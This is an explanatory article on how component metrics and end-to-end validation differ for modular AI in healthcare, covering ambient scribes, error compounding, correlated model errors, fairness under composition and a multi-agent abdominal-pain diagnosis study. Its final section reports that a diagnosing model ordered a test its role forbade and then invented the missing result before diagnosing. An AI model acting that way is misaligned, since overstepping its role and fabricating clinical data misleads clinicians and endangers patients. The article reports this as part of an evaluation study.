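# End-to-end validation and component metrics for AI systems in healthcare

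## Modular AI systems in healthcare and how they are tested

Much of the artificial intelligence in hospitals and clinics is modular, meaning that it is made up of components and the output of one becomes the input of another. One component gathers or cleans data, another interprets it, another may recommend something, and a clinician or patient acts on the final output. Developers can score each component on its own task, usually with clean inputs, and this score is called a component metric. They can also perform end-to-end validation, which means running the whole system, configured as a clinic would use it, and checking the result it is meant to produce. A product can do well on every component metric and still perform poorly as a whole, so buyers and regulators need to know which kind of test supports a claim.

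### A visit-recording tool, step by step

The ambient scribe is a convenient example because its parts are easy to tell apart and many doctors already use it. It records a consultation and drafts the clinical note that the doctor would otherwise type. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, has rolled one out to more than 7,000 physicians, according to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*.

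The process starts when microphones in a phone, tablet or laptop pick up the voices and room noise, and the device turns the sound into numbers. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) points out that each later stage works from the data the previous stage produced, with no access to the consultation itself. If the doctor feels a lump and does not mention it aloud, the software has no information about it.

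A speech recogniser then converts the numbers into text, and further software works out who spoke. Either step can fail on its own. If the software transcribes the words correctly but assigns them to the wrong speaker, a doctor's question can appear as a patient's complaint. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, describe clinics where this risk is higher than usual because relatives often speak for the patient, staff interrupt, and a single sentence may mix languages.

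Next, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict and generate language) turns the transcript into a draft note in the clinic's preferred format. The model may leave out a detail or record a symptom that the patient denied having, but the prose still reads smoothly.

Finally, the doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs. The signed note goes into the patient's record, where it informs prescriptions, billing and later decisions. People usually cite the doctor's signature as the safeguard against mistakes made earlier in the chain. Such mistakes are not rare. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes.

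Where would one measure such a system? The usual component metric for the speech recogniser is the word error rate. An evaluator lines up the machine's transcript with a human one and counts the words the machine substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), then divides by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is a weak measure because it counts every word the same. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a patient who says a spot is a little red and tender, then adds "but I don't see that larger circular rash". With background noise on the recording, the speech recogniser dropped "don't", and the note listed a rash that the patient had denied. The full sentence has fifteen words, so this error gives a word error rate of 1/15, or 6.7%. Dropping "little" would have given the same rate. Over their whole test set, steady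 background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the rate of unsafe outputs.

The note-drafting model can have its own component metric, such as the number of facts it omits when given a perfect transcript. An end-to-end measure covers the whole process from recording to note, and compares the note with what the patient said. By that measure, the note with the false rash is wrong even if the transcript was accurate on average.

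### Components, interfaces and agents

A component is any separable part of the system, such as the speech recogniser or a language model with a single task. US device law uses a broader definition, given in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation*, which covers software, raw materials, labelling and anything else that goes into a finished device. Evaluators have some choice in how finely they divide a system. For example, the drafting stage of Noteless, a commercial scribe described in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, combines several language models with custom prompts and extra rules. An evaluator could treat that stage as one component or as half a dozen.

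An interface is the point at which a component or person receives another's output. It includes the output's format and whatever that format leaves out. The transcript is one interface. Kuhn notes that overlapping or accented speech may support more than one plausible wording, but an ordinary transcript contains only one, so the drafting model receives no indication that another was almost as likely. The draft note is a second interface, between the software and the doctor. It sounds equally confident throughout, which gives the doctor little help in finding the one sentence that needs checking.

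Many products now contain a foundation model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term for a model trained on very large datasets that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks, including some its makers did not specifically train it for. Another company often supplies the model. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* reports that Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe, Note Buddy, from speech recognition and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes the notes. The hospital used GPT-4o without further training.

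Some newer systems have agents as their components. An agent is a language model that has a role, such as ordering tests, and can take actions in that role. One agent might collect the patient's history and pass a summary to a second, which chooses the tests, while a third reads the results and proposes a diagnosis. The messages between agents are interfaces, as a transcript is, but they are usually less strictly defined because free text has no required contents.

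### Where the system ends

"End-to-end" has no meaning until somebody has said where the ends are. That decision is the system boundary, and three boundaries matter in healthcare.

The narrowest end-to-end test measures the software's standalone performance. For example, testers give an AI scribe a recording and evaluate its unedited draft, or give a program that reads X-rays an image and evaluate its finding.

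A test with a wider boundary includes the user and assesses the decision or document that the user and software produce together, as a human-AI team. For the scribe, this is the signed note, along with the time it took. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* summarises a randomised trial with 238 physicians and 72,369 patient visits, in which one scribe cut documentation time by 9.5% compared with usual care. Testing the software alone could not have measured this reduction, because it depends on how long doctors spend reading and fixing drafts. The reduction also doesn't measure accuracy, and clinicians reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

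The widest test boundary is the whole course of care, ending with what happens to the patient. Here evaluators check, for example, whether a false entry in a note led to a wrong prescription, or whether patients whose scans the software flagged got treatment sooner and lived longer.

A result at one boundary may not hold at the next. A sloppy draft can still become a correct note if the doctor catches every mistake, but the final note can be wrong because of a single plausible error that the doctor misses. Widening the boundary brings the outcome closer to what patients care about, but more things besides the software influence it, so a disappointing result is harder to explain.

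Radiology has had a formal version of this ladder since 1991. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) used an adapted form to grade the published evidence on 173 products on the European market. Level 1 covers technical feasibility, level 2 the software's standalone accuracy, and level 3 comparisons of radiologists with and without the software. Level 4 covers the effect on treatment decisions, level 5 the effect on patients' health, and level 6 the cost to society. Up to March 2023, 34% of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence, 35% had evidence no higher than level 2, and 31% had evidence above that. A comparison of radiologists' readings is enough to place a product in the 31%, even if no study has measured its effect on patients. A later review of 21 radiology studies, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*,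 found none that had assessed patient outcomes.

### Counting right and wrong answers

When software answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, evaluators compare its answers with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the truth. This might be a biopsy or the agreed opinion of several experts. Suppose a program examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the condition.

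| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the patient | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Software does not flag the patient | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%. A doctor who sees a flag can use this value to judge how likely the patient is to have the condition.

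Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 are ill, it flags 8 of them correctly and 99 healthy people wrongly, and its positive predictive value falls to about 7%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, rises as the condition becomes rarer and can be high even if the program is useless. In that clinic, a program that never flagged anybody would score 99%. This matters for chains because an earlier component often decides which patients a later one sees, which changes how common the condition is among them.

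Most such programs produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the program flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But a product in use runs at one threshold, and two products with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at the thresholds chosen for them.

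### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification by the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation by the question "Was the right end product realized?" To verify a scribe, a tester checks it against its written specification, which might require a word error rate under some limit and a note within a minute. To validate it, the tester has typical clinicians use it under realistic conditions and checks whether it does what they need.

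An end-to-end test can serve either verification or validation. NASA runs such tests to show that the interfaces are compatible and that the complete system functions as desired. A company that plays recordings through its entire scribe and checks the notes against its own specification has verified the product from end to end, but it does not yet know whether the specification was the right one.

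The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) makes a related distinction between analytical or technical validation, which establishes that the software processes its input correctly and reliably, and clinical validation, which establishes that using the output achieves the intended purpose in the target population and in the context of care. Clinical validation in this sense does not have to measure survival or recovery, because the forum counts outcomes tied to the software's function, such as a diagnosis, as clinically meaningful. The law firm Sheppard Mullin reported in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) that the FDA withdrew its own version of the document on 7 January 2026, so it is no longer current American guidance. *Beyond the algorithm* (Adapa, Kotte and colleagues, 2026) still separates technical validation from clinical evaluation,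 and adds the assessment of real-world impact, such as safety, cost and fit with clinical work. The paper holds that none of these is enough alone.

Machine-learning researchers often use "validation" for a step during development in which they compare a few candidate models and adjust their settings. The FDA calls that step tuning and has a separate regulatory definition for "validation". A paper that reports good "validation accuracy" may therefore describe a model that nobody has yet tested on independent data or in a clinic.

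### Why developers test components alone

Testing components separately has practical advantages, most obviously lower cost. Once a company owns a few hundred recordings with careful human transcripts, it can score every new version of its speech recogniser overnight, without a doctor or patient in the room. Whole workflows are much harder to test. *A Paradigm Shift in ML Validation* (Desai, 2023) argues that performance on a single task is often a poor guide to the quality of the full workflow, but it also lists obstacles to testing the full workflow: hospitals rarely publish their workflows, no two hospitals work quite alike, and correct answers for every stage are scarce and expensive to collect.

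Component tests also locate faults. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) traced why facts were missing from draft notes on 3,000 real primary-care visits, using a language model to sort the causes and clinical experts to curate the categories. Missing context from the patient's chart accounted for 33% of the gaps and omissions by the drafting model for another 15%, and a better speech recogniser would have fixed neither. An end-to-end score alone would not have shown the developers where to focus their work.

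Different companies make different parts, and a supplier of speech recognition cannot test its product inside every system that might one day contain it. The American quality rules that took effect in February 2026 reflect this. They bind the maker of the finished device and only encourage component makers to consider them, so whoever assembles the product must show that it works. NASA requires engineers who reuse a part to verify and validate it for the new system, and tells them not to rely on the part's "pedigree" in the old one.

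Component testing is therefore more advanced than testing of complete systems. Kuhn considers research on speech recognition, speaker attribution and text generation much more mature than research on scribes as complete products. When companies do evaluate complete scribes, buyers may be unable to compare the results. Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed four organisations that build or deploy scribes in India and found that each used a private evaluation method that was not comparable with the others'.

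A hospital choosing a product is likely to have component scores but to want to know how the product will work for its own doctors and patients. Whether the scores can be used to predict this is an empirical question. The easiest case should be the best-of-breed system, which a developer assembles by picking the top-scoring component for each task. Tests need to show whether that system performs best and, if it doesn't, where its advantage is lost between the components, the clinician and the patient.

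## Why component scores do not determine system performance

Suppose a company offers a hospital a system with five components and reports that each one gives the right output 95% of the time. The system as a whole could be right much less often than that, or in some cases more often, and the hospital cannot tell which from the five scores. This is partly because of how the error rates combine and partly because of what happens when one component's output becomes another's input.

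### Five components at 95%

Start with a chain in which any wrong output spoils the result, so that the system is right only when all five components are right. If their errors are independent, meaning that a failure in one component makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If a system is right only when every component is right, and the components err independently, its accuracy is the product of the component accuracies (the series formula). A system of five components that are each right 95% of the time is therefore right for about 77 patients in 100, and a system of ten such components is right for about 60. For a five-component system to be right 95% of the time, each component would need to be right about 99% of the time.

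Errors need not be independent, though, and without that assumption the figure can lie anywhere from 75% to 95%. If each of the five components fails on five of 100 patients, the best case is that they all fail on the same five, and the other 95 get the right result. The figure cannot be higher, because a single component's failures are enough to give five patients a wrong result. The components produce 25 failures in total, so in the worst case each failure affects a different patient and 75 patients get the right result.

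For m components that are right with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the same reasoning gives

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all right) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

The lower limit on the probability that every component is right is 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that would be negative. It quickly becomes useless, since it is already zero for four components that are each right 75% of the time. Both the lower and upper limits are attainable, so nobody can narrow the range without more information. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies these bounds to chains of language-model agents.

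The series formula gives a figure near the bottom of the range because it assumes that failures are independent, and rare independent failures seldom affect the same patient. Real failures often coincide. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, tested a chain of three components that find names in news text, link each name to a database entry and sort the entries by type. Kotte set each component's tolerance so that the component should meet it on 90% of inputs. If failures were independent, all three components would meet their tolerances on 72.9% of inputs, but they did so on 86.5%. The failures were concentrated in the hardest fifth of the sentences, as ranked by the first component's confidence. All three components succeeded on only 30% of those sentences, compared with 100% of the rest.

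All of this assumes that the 95% scores hold in use, and that the system is right exactly when all its components are. The first assumption may fail because the company probably measured each score on clean inputs. A component that receives another's output may do worse, and the system can then be right less than 75% of the time. The second may fail because a later component, or a doctor, may correct an earlier mistake, and the system can then be right more than 95% of the time.

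### Changed inputs at the interface

Scoring a note-drafting model on careful human transcripts measures its performance on inputs it will rarely receive, because in use it works from the speech recogniser's output. Suppose that in the five-component chain each component after the first is right 95% of the time on clean inputs but 90% of the time on its predecessor's ordinary output. With independent errors, the system is right 0.95 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 62% of the time, well below the supposed minimum of 75%. The bound is still valid, but the developer calculated the 75% from accuracy on clean inputs.

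In Kotte's experiment, joint success fell to 64.8% on Twitter posts and 59.0% on Wikipedia text when the chain ran with tolerances set on news articles. If all three components had still met their tolerances 90% of the time, joint success would have been at least 70%, so at least one component must have fallen below 90%. The first component, which finds the names, had done so.

An interface can also lose information. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) compared pipelines of language models, each handling one step of a problem, with a single model call that handled the whole problem. The pipelines did worse, and repairing the interfaces recovered about two thirds of the lost performance. The repaired pipelines still averaged 7 percentage points below the single call and beat it in only 127 of 444 comparisons. These figures may not apply to clinical text, because the problems were mostly mathematical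 and the performance loss looked smaller on the only non-mathematical task that gave a clean measurement.

Earlier components also determine which patients later ones examine. The program described earlier, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, examined 1,000 patients, of whom 100 were ill, and flagged 80 ill patients and 90 healthy ones. If a second program with the same two scores re-examines these 170 patients, and its scores hold for this group, it confirms 64 of the ill and 9 of the healthy. The system's sensitivity is therefore 64%, although each program's is 80%, while its positive predictive value is 88%, up from 47% for the first program alone.

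The second program might also be less accurate here than it was in testing. The 90 healthy people who reach it are those whose scans a similar program already flagged as abnormal, so it will probably flag more than nine of them by mistake. A test on a general population would not have shown this.

### Correlated errors

When every component in a chain must be right, the system fails less often if the components make errors on the same cases than if they make them on different ones. When one component backs up another, the system fails more often if their errors coincide. Suppose two programs read each scan, each misses 5% of tumours, and the system misses a tumour only if both programs do. The system misses 0.25% of tumours if the programs' errors are independent, but 5% if they miss the same tumours, even though the component scores are identical in both cases.

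Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how independent language models' errors are by running 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures, but choosing one from another company made no significant further difference.

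In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce a match one-third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who picks the two top-scoring models, one to write a clinical note and one to check it, may therefore get a checker that misses the first model's mistakes.

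Improving one component can make the whole system perform worse. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) warns of this in ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs a system combines. An ensemble works well when its members make different mistakes. If an engineer improves one member but its remaining mistakes match the others' more closely, the ensemble's accuracy can fall.

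*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a system that sorts computer-security alarms by severity. The system has two classifiers and takes the more severe rating when they disagree. Each classifier was wrong on a little over 19% of alarms. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of alarms, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The researchers then made one classifier larger and changed its inputs slightly, which raised its accuracy from 80.27% to 80.74%. The two classifiers disagreed less often after the change, so the cautious rule applied less often, and the share of alarms that the system rated too low rose from 1.83% to 2.18%.

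A repeat of the comparison used hospital records to predict which patients with diabetes would be readmitted. The rate of under-rating rose from 13.70% to 13.83%, a difference of about 26 cases in 20,354. This change is in the same direction as the first result but is too small to be strong evidence on its own.

### A component metric that tracks the wrong thing

Word error rate is an example of a poor component metric. It gives an AI scribe's omission of "don't" no more weight than any other single-word error, even though the omission can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Improving a component's score on such a metric may not improve the system.

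In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied cases where improving a component makes the system worse. They define a self-defeating improvement as replacing a component with one that scores better on its own test, after which a later component performs worse even though its developers have retrained it on the new input. The retraining rules out the possibility that the later component does worse only because it was trained on the old input.

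Their experiment used a system like those in self-driving cars. One model estimates distances by comparing images from two side-by-side cameras, and other models use those distances to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained a second version of the distance model with a different objective, and its average error on its own test fell from 1.28 to 1.21. After they retrained the detectors, the car detection score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100 with one detector design and from 33.64 to 32.78 with another.

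The new distance model had a lower average error because it was more accurate for nearby objects, but it was less accurate for distant ones, and most cars are fairly far from the camera. When the researchers supplied exact distances, in effect a component substitution test, the first car detector scored 68.06. More accurate distances can therefore help, but a lower average error does not guarantee more accuracy at the ranges that matter for detection.

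Pedestrian detection failed for a different reason. The researchers scored it only within 20 metres, where the new distance model was better, but one detector's score still fell from 34.42 to 27.64. Its training examples had included more distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and these examples seem to have impaired what it learned about people in general. When trained only on nearby pedestrians, the same detector scored 34.20 with the new distances and 30.53 with the old.

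Wu and colleagues split the error of a two-component system, over and above the lowest error achievable, into three terms:

system's excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error comes from information that the first component has lost or distorted and that no later component could recover. For example, a model might get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which would make it less useful to a later model that identifies the breed. Approximation error occurs when the later component is too simple a type of model to make good use of its input, and estimation error occurs when it has too few training examples to learn how. Improving the first component's score does not guarantee that any of these errors will decrease. The car result probably reflects upstream error, and the pedestrian result probably reflects approximation or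 estimation error.

Changes that each improve a system on their own may produce less than the sum of their gains when combined. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) examined systems that search for documents and give them to a language model to answer from. The basic version scored 0.412 on a measure of how well it ranked documents, where 1 is perfect. Adding up the gains from four improvements, each tested separately, gave an expected score of 0.667. With all four in place, the system scored 0.483, achieving only 28% of the expected gain.

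*MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises its own instructions over repeated rounds. In one round it accepted seven changes at once, each of which was safe on its own. The balance between its two kinds of error then reversed, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds did not correct this.

### Compensation

Sometimes a system works because errors in two of its components cancel out. For example, a hospital might want a doctor alerted to every lesion of 30 mL or more. One component, a segmenter, outlines the lesion on a scan and calculates its volume, and a second alerts a doctor if that volume reaches a threshold. If the segmenter overstates volumes by 10%, it reports a 30 mL lesion as 33 mL. Engineers can offset this error by setting the threshold at 33 mL, so that the system alerts a doctor to the lesions the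 hospital intended.

Then the segmenter's developer corrects the fault, and nobody changes the threshold.

| True volume | Old segmenter | Alert at 33 mL? | Corrected segmenter | Alert at 33 mL? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 mL | 30.8 mL | No | 28 mL | No |
| 30 mL | 33.0 mL | Yes | 30 mL | No |
| 32 mL | 35.2 mL | Yes | 32 mL | No |
| 34 mL | 37.4 mL | Yes | 34 mL | Yes |

The segmenter's volume error has fallen from 10% to zero, and the system now misses every lesion from 30 mL up to 33 mL. Before the correction, the complete system made no mistakes, even though the segmenter would have scored zero on a component test that accepted only volumes within 5% of the true volume.

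Sculley and colleagues at Google describe the same hazard in general terms. A model trained on a miscalibrated input adjusts to the error, so correcting that input without notice can make the model perform worse. Thresholds that engineers set by hand also go out of date when a model changes. Sculley and colleagues call the underlying problem entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They add that when engineers stack models that each correct the one before, improving any single model eventually harms the system.

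Changing a component is most dangerous when the people who change it do not know who uses its output. A company that supplies a foundation model to thousands of customers cannot know that one of them has tuned an alert threshold to suit the model's quirks. Sculley and colleagues suggest using a frozen copy of the old version until engineers have checked the new one, although this means running an outdated component in the meantime.

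### Fairness under composition

Fairness, like accuracy, can be lost when a developer combines components. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved that components that are each fair alone can form an unfair system, and that a carefully designed system can be fair even when its components look unfair.

Dwork and Ilvento give an example in which a program selects people for a benefit, such as a place in a clinic. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance of selection. In group A, half the people have a 50% chance and the other half are certain to be selected, so the average is also 75%. The program is fair by a common standard, which requires equal selection rates between groups. But if everyone applies twice and needs only one success, group B's rate rises to 1 − 0.25² = 93.75%. In group A, half the people are still certain to be selected and the other half now have a chance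 of 1 − 0.5² = 75%, so the average is 87.5%. The groups' rates now differ by 6.25 percentage points, although the program itself has not changed. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the standard is partly at fault, since no two people's chances have moved further apart.

Components that are each fair can also form an unfair system when they compete. Suppose a nurse can make one call to each patient, and a diabetes program can use the call only if a heart-failure program doesn't. Two patients have the same need for a diabetes call, and the diabetes program fairly gives each a 50% chance when the call is available. But the heart-failure program, with good reason, uses the first patient's call 60% of the time and the second's 20% of the time. The first patient therefore has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance of a diabetes call, and the second has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance. Dwork and Ilvento show that for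 any two such tasks there are fair components that produce this kind of result, whatever rule decides between them when both select the same person. Their remedy is to pick one program at random and run only that one, which restores fairness but reduces the total number of calls.

They conclude that testing components separately cannot reliably show whether the system is fair. A hospital that audits each program for bias and finds none still has to audit the care patients receive.

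### When component evidence is enough

Better components often do make better systems in practice, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) compares an AI system to a computer, where a faster processor or more memory usually improves overall performance. According to the paper, developers can choose components separately if the system's performance never falls when a component's performance rises, and if the ranking of candidates for each position stays the same whatever occupies the other positions. A best-of-breed system depends on these assumptions. Where they hold, component scores are enough to choose the best combination, but not to show how good it will be. The assumptions fail for the car detector and the alarm system, so developers have to check them for each system.

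Developers can also design a component metric to track system performance. *Optimas* (2025) calls a component's score aligned if, for any input, the output with the higher score also leads to the better final result. The method learns such scores by feeding alternative outputs of a component through the rest of the system many times and averaging the results, and it has to keep adapting them as the system changes. This makes the component metric trustworthy, but only with continued runs of the downstream components.

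Assume-guarantee contracts are more ambitious. Each contract guarantees the quality of a component's output for a stated range of inputs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) sets out the logic for two components. An engineer shows that the first component's output always has some property A, and that the second component delivers the desired result whenever A holds. This proves the result for the whole system without testing the two together.

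A contract would have prevented the accident with the lesions. Suppose the segmenter's developer promises volumes within 10% of the truth for scans of a stated type and quality. The engineers who build the alert then have to allow for readings 10% too low, so they set the threshold at 27 mL to catch every lesion of 30 mL or more. Both the old and corrected segmenters are accurate to within 10%, so these lesions still trigger alerts after the update. The lower threshold does cause more unnecessary alerts, because the old segmenter measures a 24.5 mL lesion as 27 mL. The 33 mL threshold avoided these alerts, but it relied on the old segmenter's 10% overestimate, which nobody had promised to preserve.

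Bhardwaj and colleagues list four conditions for a handoff between agents. The first agent's output must be of a type the second accepts, and the first agent's guarantees must cover the second's assumptions. The first agent's rules must not allow anything the second's rules forbid. If the first agent makes an error and recovers, its output must still meet the second's assumptions. When the guarantees hold only with some probability, multiplying the probabilities also requires independence. Without it, the failure rates can add up, so five components must each meet their guarantees 99% of the time to ensure 95% for the system.

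The best evidence that contracts can work with learned components comes from outside medicine. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) analysed a simulated emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a machine-learning model, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings, which always equals the radar or laser reading or lies between them. So when the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is accurate too, however wrong the camera is. The researchers could prove this and run all their tests under the remaining conditions. This gave a stronger guarantee than the same amount of testing on the complete system would have given. When an engineer changes one component, only that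 component needs new tests.

However, the learned component in this design had no performance guarantee. The engineers arranged the other components so that its errors did not matter in good conditions, and they tested the system in conditions where its errors might matter. Few clinical products have two instruments with guaranteed performance that together can override the model, and in an AI scribe, learned components perform nearly all of the task.

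A developer can often promise less about a learned component than about ordinary software, because correct output is harder to define. For a program that converts units or calculates a dose from body weight, engineers can write down the correct output and check it. According to the 2018 paper on compositional verification, researchers had no agreed formal definition of correctness for neural networks. Wu and colleagues say that learned models rarely behave like interchangeable parts because they lack an explicit specification. A developer can promise that a segmenter's volumes will be within 10% of an expert's, but it is much harder to define a complete and accurate summary of a consultation.

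Some limits on a component's inputs are also hard to check. A system can check a scan's resolution before accepting it, but it has no such test for "clear speech" or "a typical patient", and Kotte's chain kept running on Twitter posts after its tolerances had stopped holding. A component's promised performance is also an average over some population of cases, and a particular hospital's patients may differ from that population.

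Data on how components behave together can narrow the range of system performance that their separate scores allow. Kotte found that a single tolerance based on the worst of the three components' scores in each complete run raised joint success on news text from 86.5% to 96.4%. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated a guaranteed minimum success rate for a four-component chain without assuming that the components were independent. The minimum was 25% when they used each component's success rate and how often each pair succeeded together, and 41% when they added how often each group of three succeeded together. All of these figures come from running the components on the same cases. If a developer has already run the complete chain on those cases, Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer simply to count how often the whole chain succeeded.

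## Experiments that assemble a diagnostic system from separately tested models

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) scored eight language models on three tasks involved in diagnosing abdominal pain. They combined the best model for each task into a "best-of-breed" system, which correctly diagnosed 67.7% of 1,190 patients from their records. The best of the other systems reached 77.4%, and the best single model, doing all three tasks itself, reached 75.6%.

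### The patients and the tasks

The records come from MIMIC-CDM, a collection of 2,400 real cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. All the patients came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain, and each had one of four conditions: appendicitis (957 patients), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder; 648), pancreatitis (538), or diverticulitis (inflamed small pouches in the bowel wall; 257). Each record contains the patient's history, physical examination findings, laboratory results and written reports of scans. Underscores replace any mention of the diagnosis.

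The researchers divided the work into three tasks. In information gathering, a model read the patient's history and requested examinations, laboratory tests and scans. In interpretation, it labeled each laboratory value as high, normal or low. In diagnosis, it ranked the most likely conditions, and the main accuracy figure counted only the top-ranked one. A separate copy of GPT-4o looked up the requested results, so a model could obtain only what the hospital had recorded.

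The eight models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini; Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro and Gemini-2.0-Flash; Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet; Meta's Llama-3.3-70b; and DeepSeek-R1. All are well behind the models of late 2026.

### Choosing a model for each task

The researchers used 20 cases to write the instructions, then split the rest into 1,190 for choosing components and 1,190 for the final test. Each model did all three tasks alone on the selection cases, and the researchers scored each task separately.

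They scored information gathering by a ratio:

gathering score = coverage ÷ average number of tests per patient

Coverage is the share of guideline-recommended categories from which the model requested at least one item. For appendicitis, the recommendations include blood tests for inflammation and a check for tenderness at a particular point on the abdomen. Dividing coverage by the number of tests favors models that order fewer tests, which matters because unnecessary tests cost money and burden patients. A model that orders almost nothing could get a high ratio by accident, so only models with coverage above 0.5 qualified.

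GPT-4o had the highest gathering score, 0.107, with coverage of 0.64. GPT-4.1 performed best at interpretation, labelling 85.4% of laboratory values correctly. Gemini-2.0-Flash made the most correct diagnoses, 78.0%, followed by GPT-4o with 76.5%. The best-of-breed system therefore used GPT-4o to gather, GPT-4.1 to interpret and Gemini-2.0-Flash to diagnose.

The final test compared 8 single-agent systems with 26 multi-agent systems, including the best-of-breed one, out of 512 possible ways to assign eight models to three tasks. In the multi-agent systems, a simple program passed the work from one agent to the next in a fixed order. The gathering agent requested tests until it signalled that it had finished, up to a limit of ten turns. The diagnosing agent then received the whole exchange and had to answer without requesting more tests.

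### Results on the test cases

| System | Gathers | Interprets | Diagnoses | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top multi-agent system | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4o | 77.4% |
| Best single agent | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 75.6% |
| Best-of-breed system | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 67.7% |

The top system used two of the best-of-breed system's models in nearly reversed roles. GPT-4o made the diagnosis instead of gathering information, and Gemini-2.0-Flash handled both gathering and interpretation.

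The best-of-breed system did very well on its component metrics. It beat 80% of the other multi-agent systems on the gathering score and 76% on interpretation, and its laboratory tests cost about $14 per patient, compared with $50 for the top system. But it beat only two of those 25 systems in diagnostic accuracy. Across all 34 systems, the rank correlation between gathering score and accuracy was −0.057, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

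Every system diagnosed the same patients, so the researchers could compare two systems case by case. The top system was right in 921 cases and the best-of-breed system in 805, a difference of 116. Only the top system was right in 174 cases, so there must be about 58 cases in which only the best-of-breed system was right.

| | Best-of-breed right | Best-of-breed wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top system right | 747 | 174 | 921 |
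| Top system wrong | 58 | 211 | 269 |
| Total | 805 | 385 | 1,190 |

McNemar's test is the standard way to analyse such a table. It ignores the 958 cases in which both systems were right or both were wrong, because these cannot show which is better, and asks whether the other 232 divide more unevenly than coin flips would. If b and c are the numbers of cases that only one system got right, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (174 − 58) / √232 ≈ 7.6

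When two systems are equally accurate, z rarely falls outside the range of about −2 to 2, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a value of 7.6. (McNemar's statistic is usually given as the square of z.) Bedi and colleagues put the gap at 9.75 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.11 to 12.38. On the test cases, a hospital that replaced the best-of-breed system with the top one would correct 174 diagnoses but get 58 wrong that had been right.

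### From missing data to an invented test result

The error analysis describes a typical sequence in the best-of-breed system. For a patient with pancreatitis, GPT-4o requests a few tests and signals that it has finished without requesting a scan. GPT-4.1 then labels the laboratory values as high or low, which it can do perfectly without the scan. Gemini-2.0-Flash has too little information for a diagnosis and orders another test, which its role does not allow. No result comes back, so it makes one up and gives a diagnosis.

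The component metrics do not register any of this. The gathering score may even rise, because GPT-4o ordered one test fewer.

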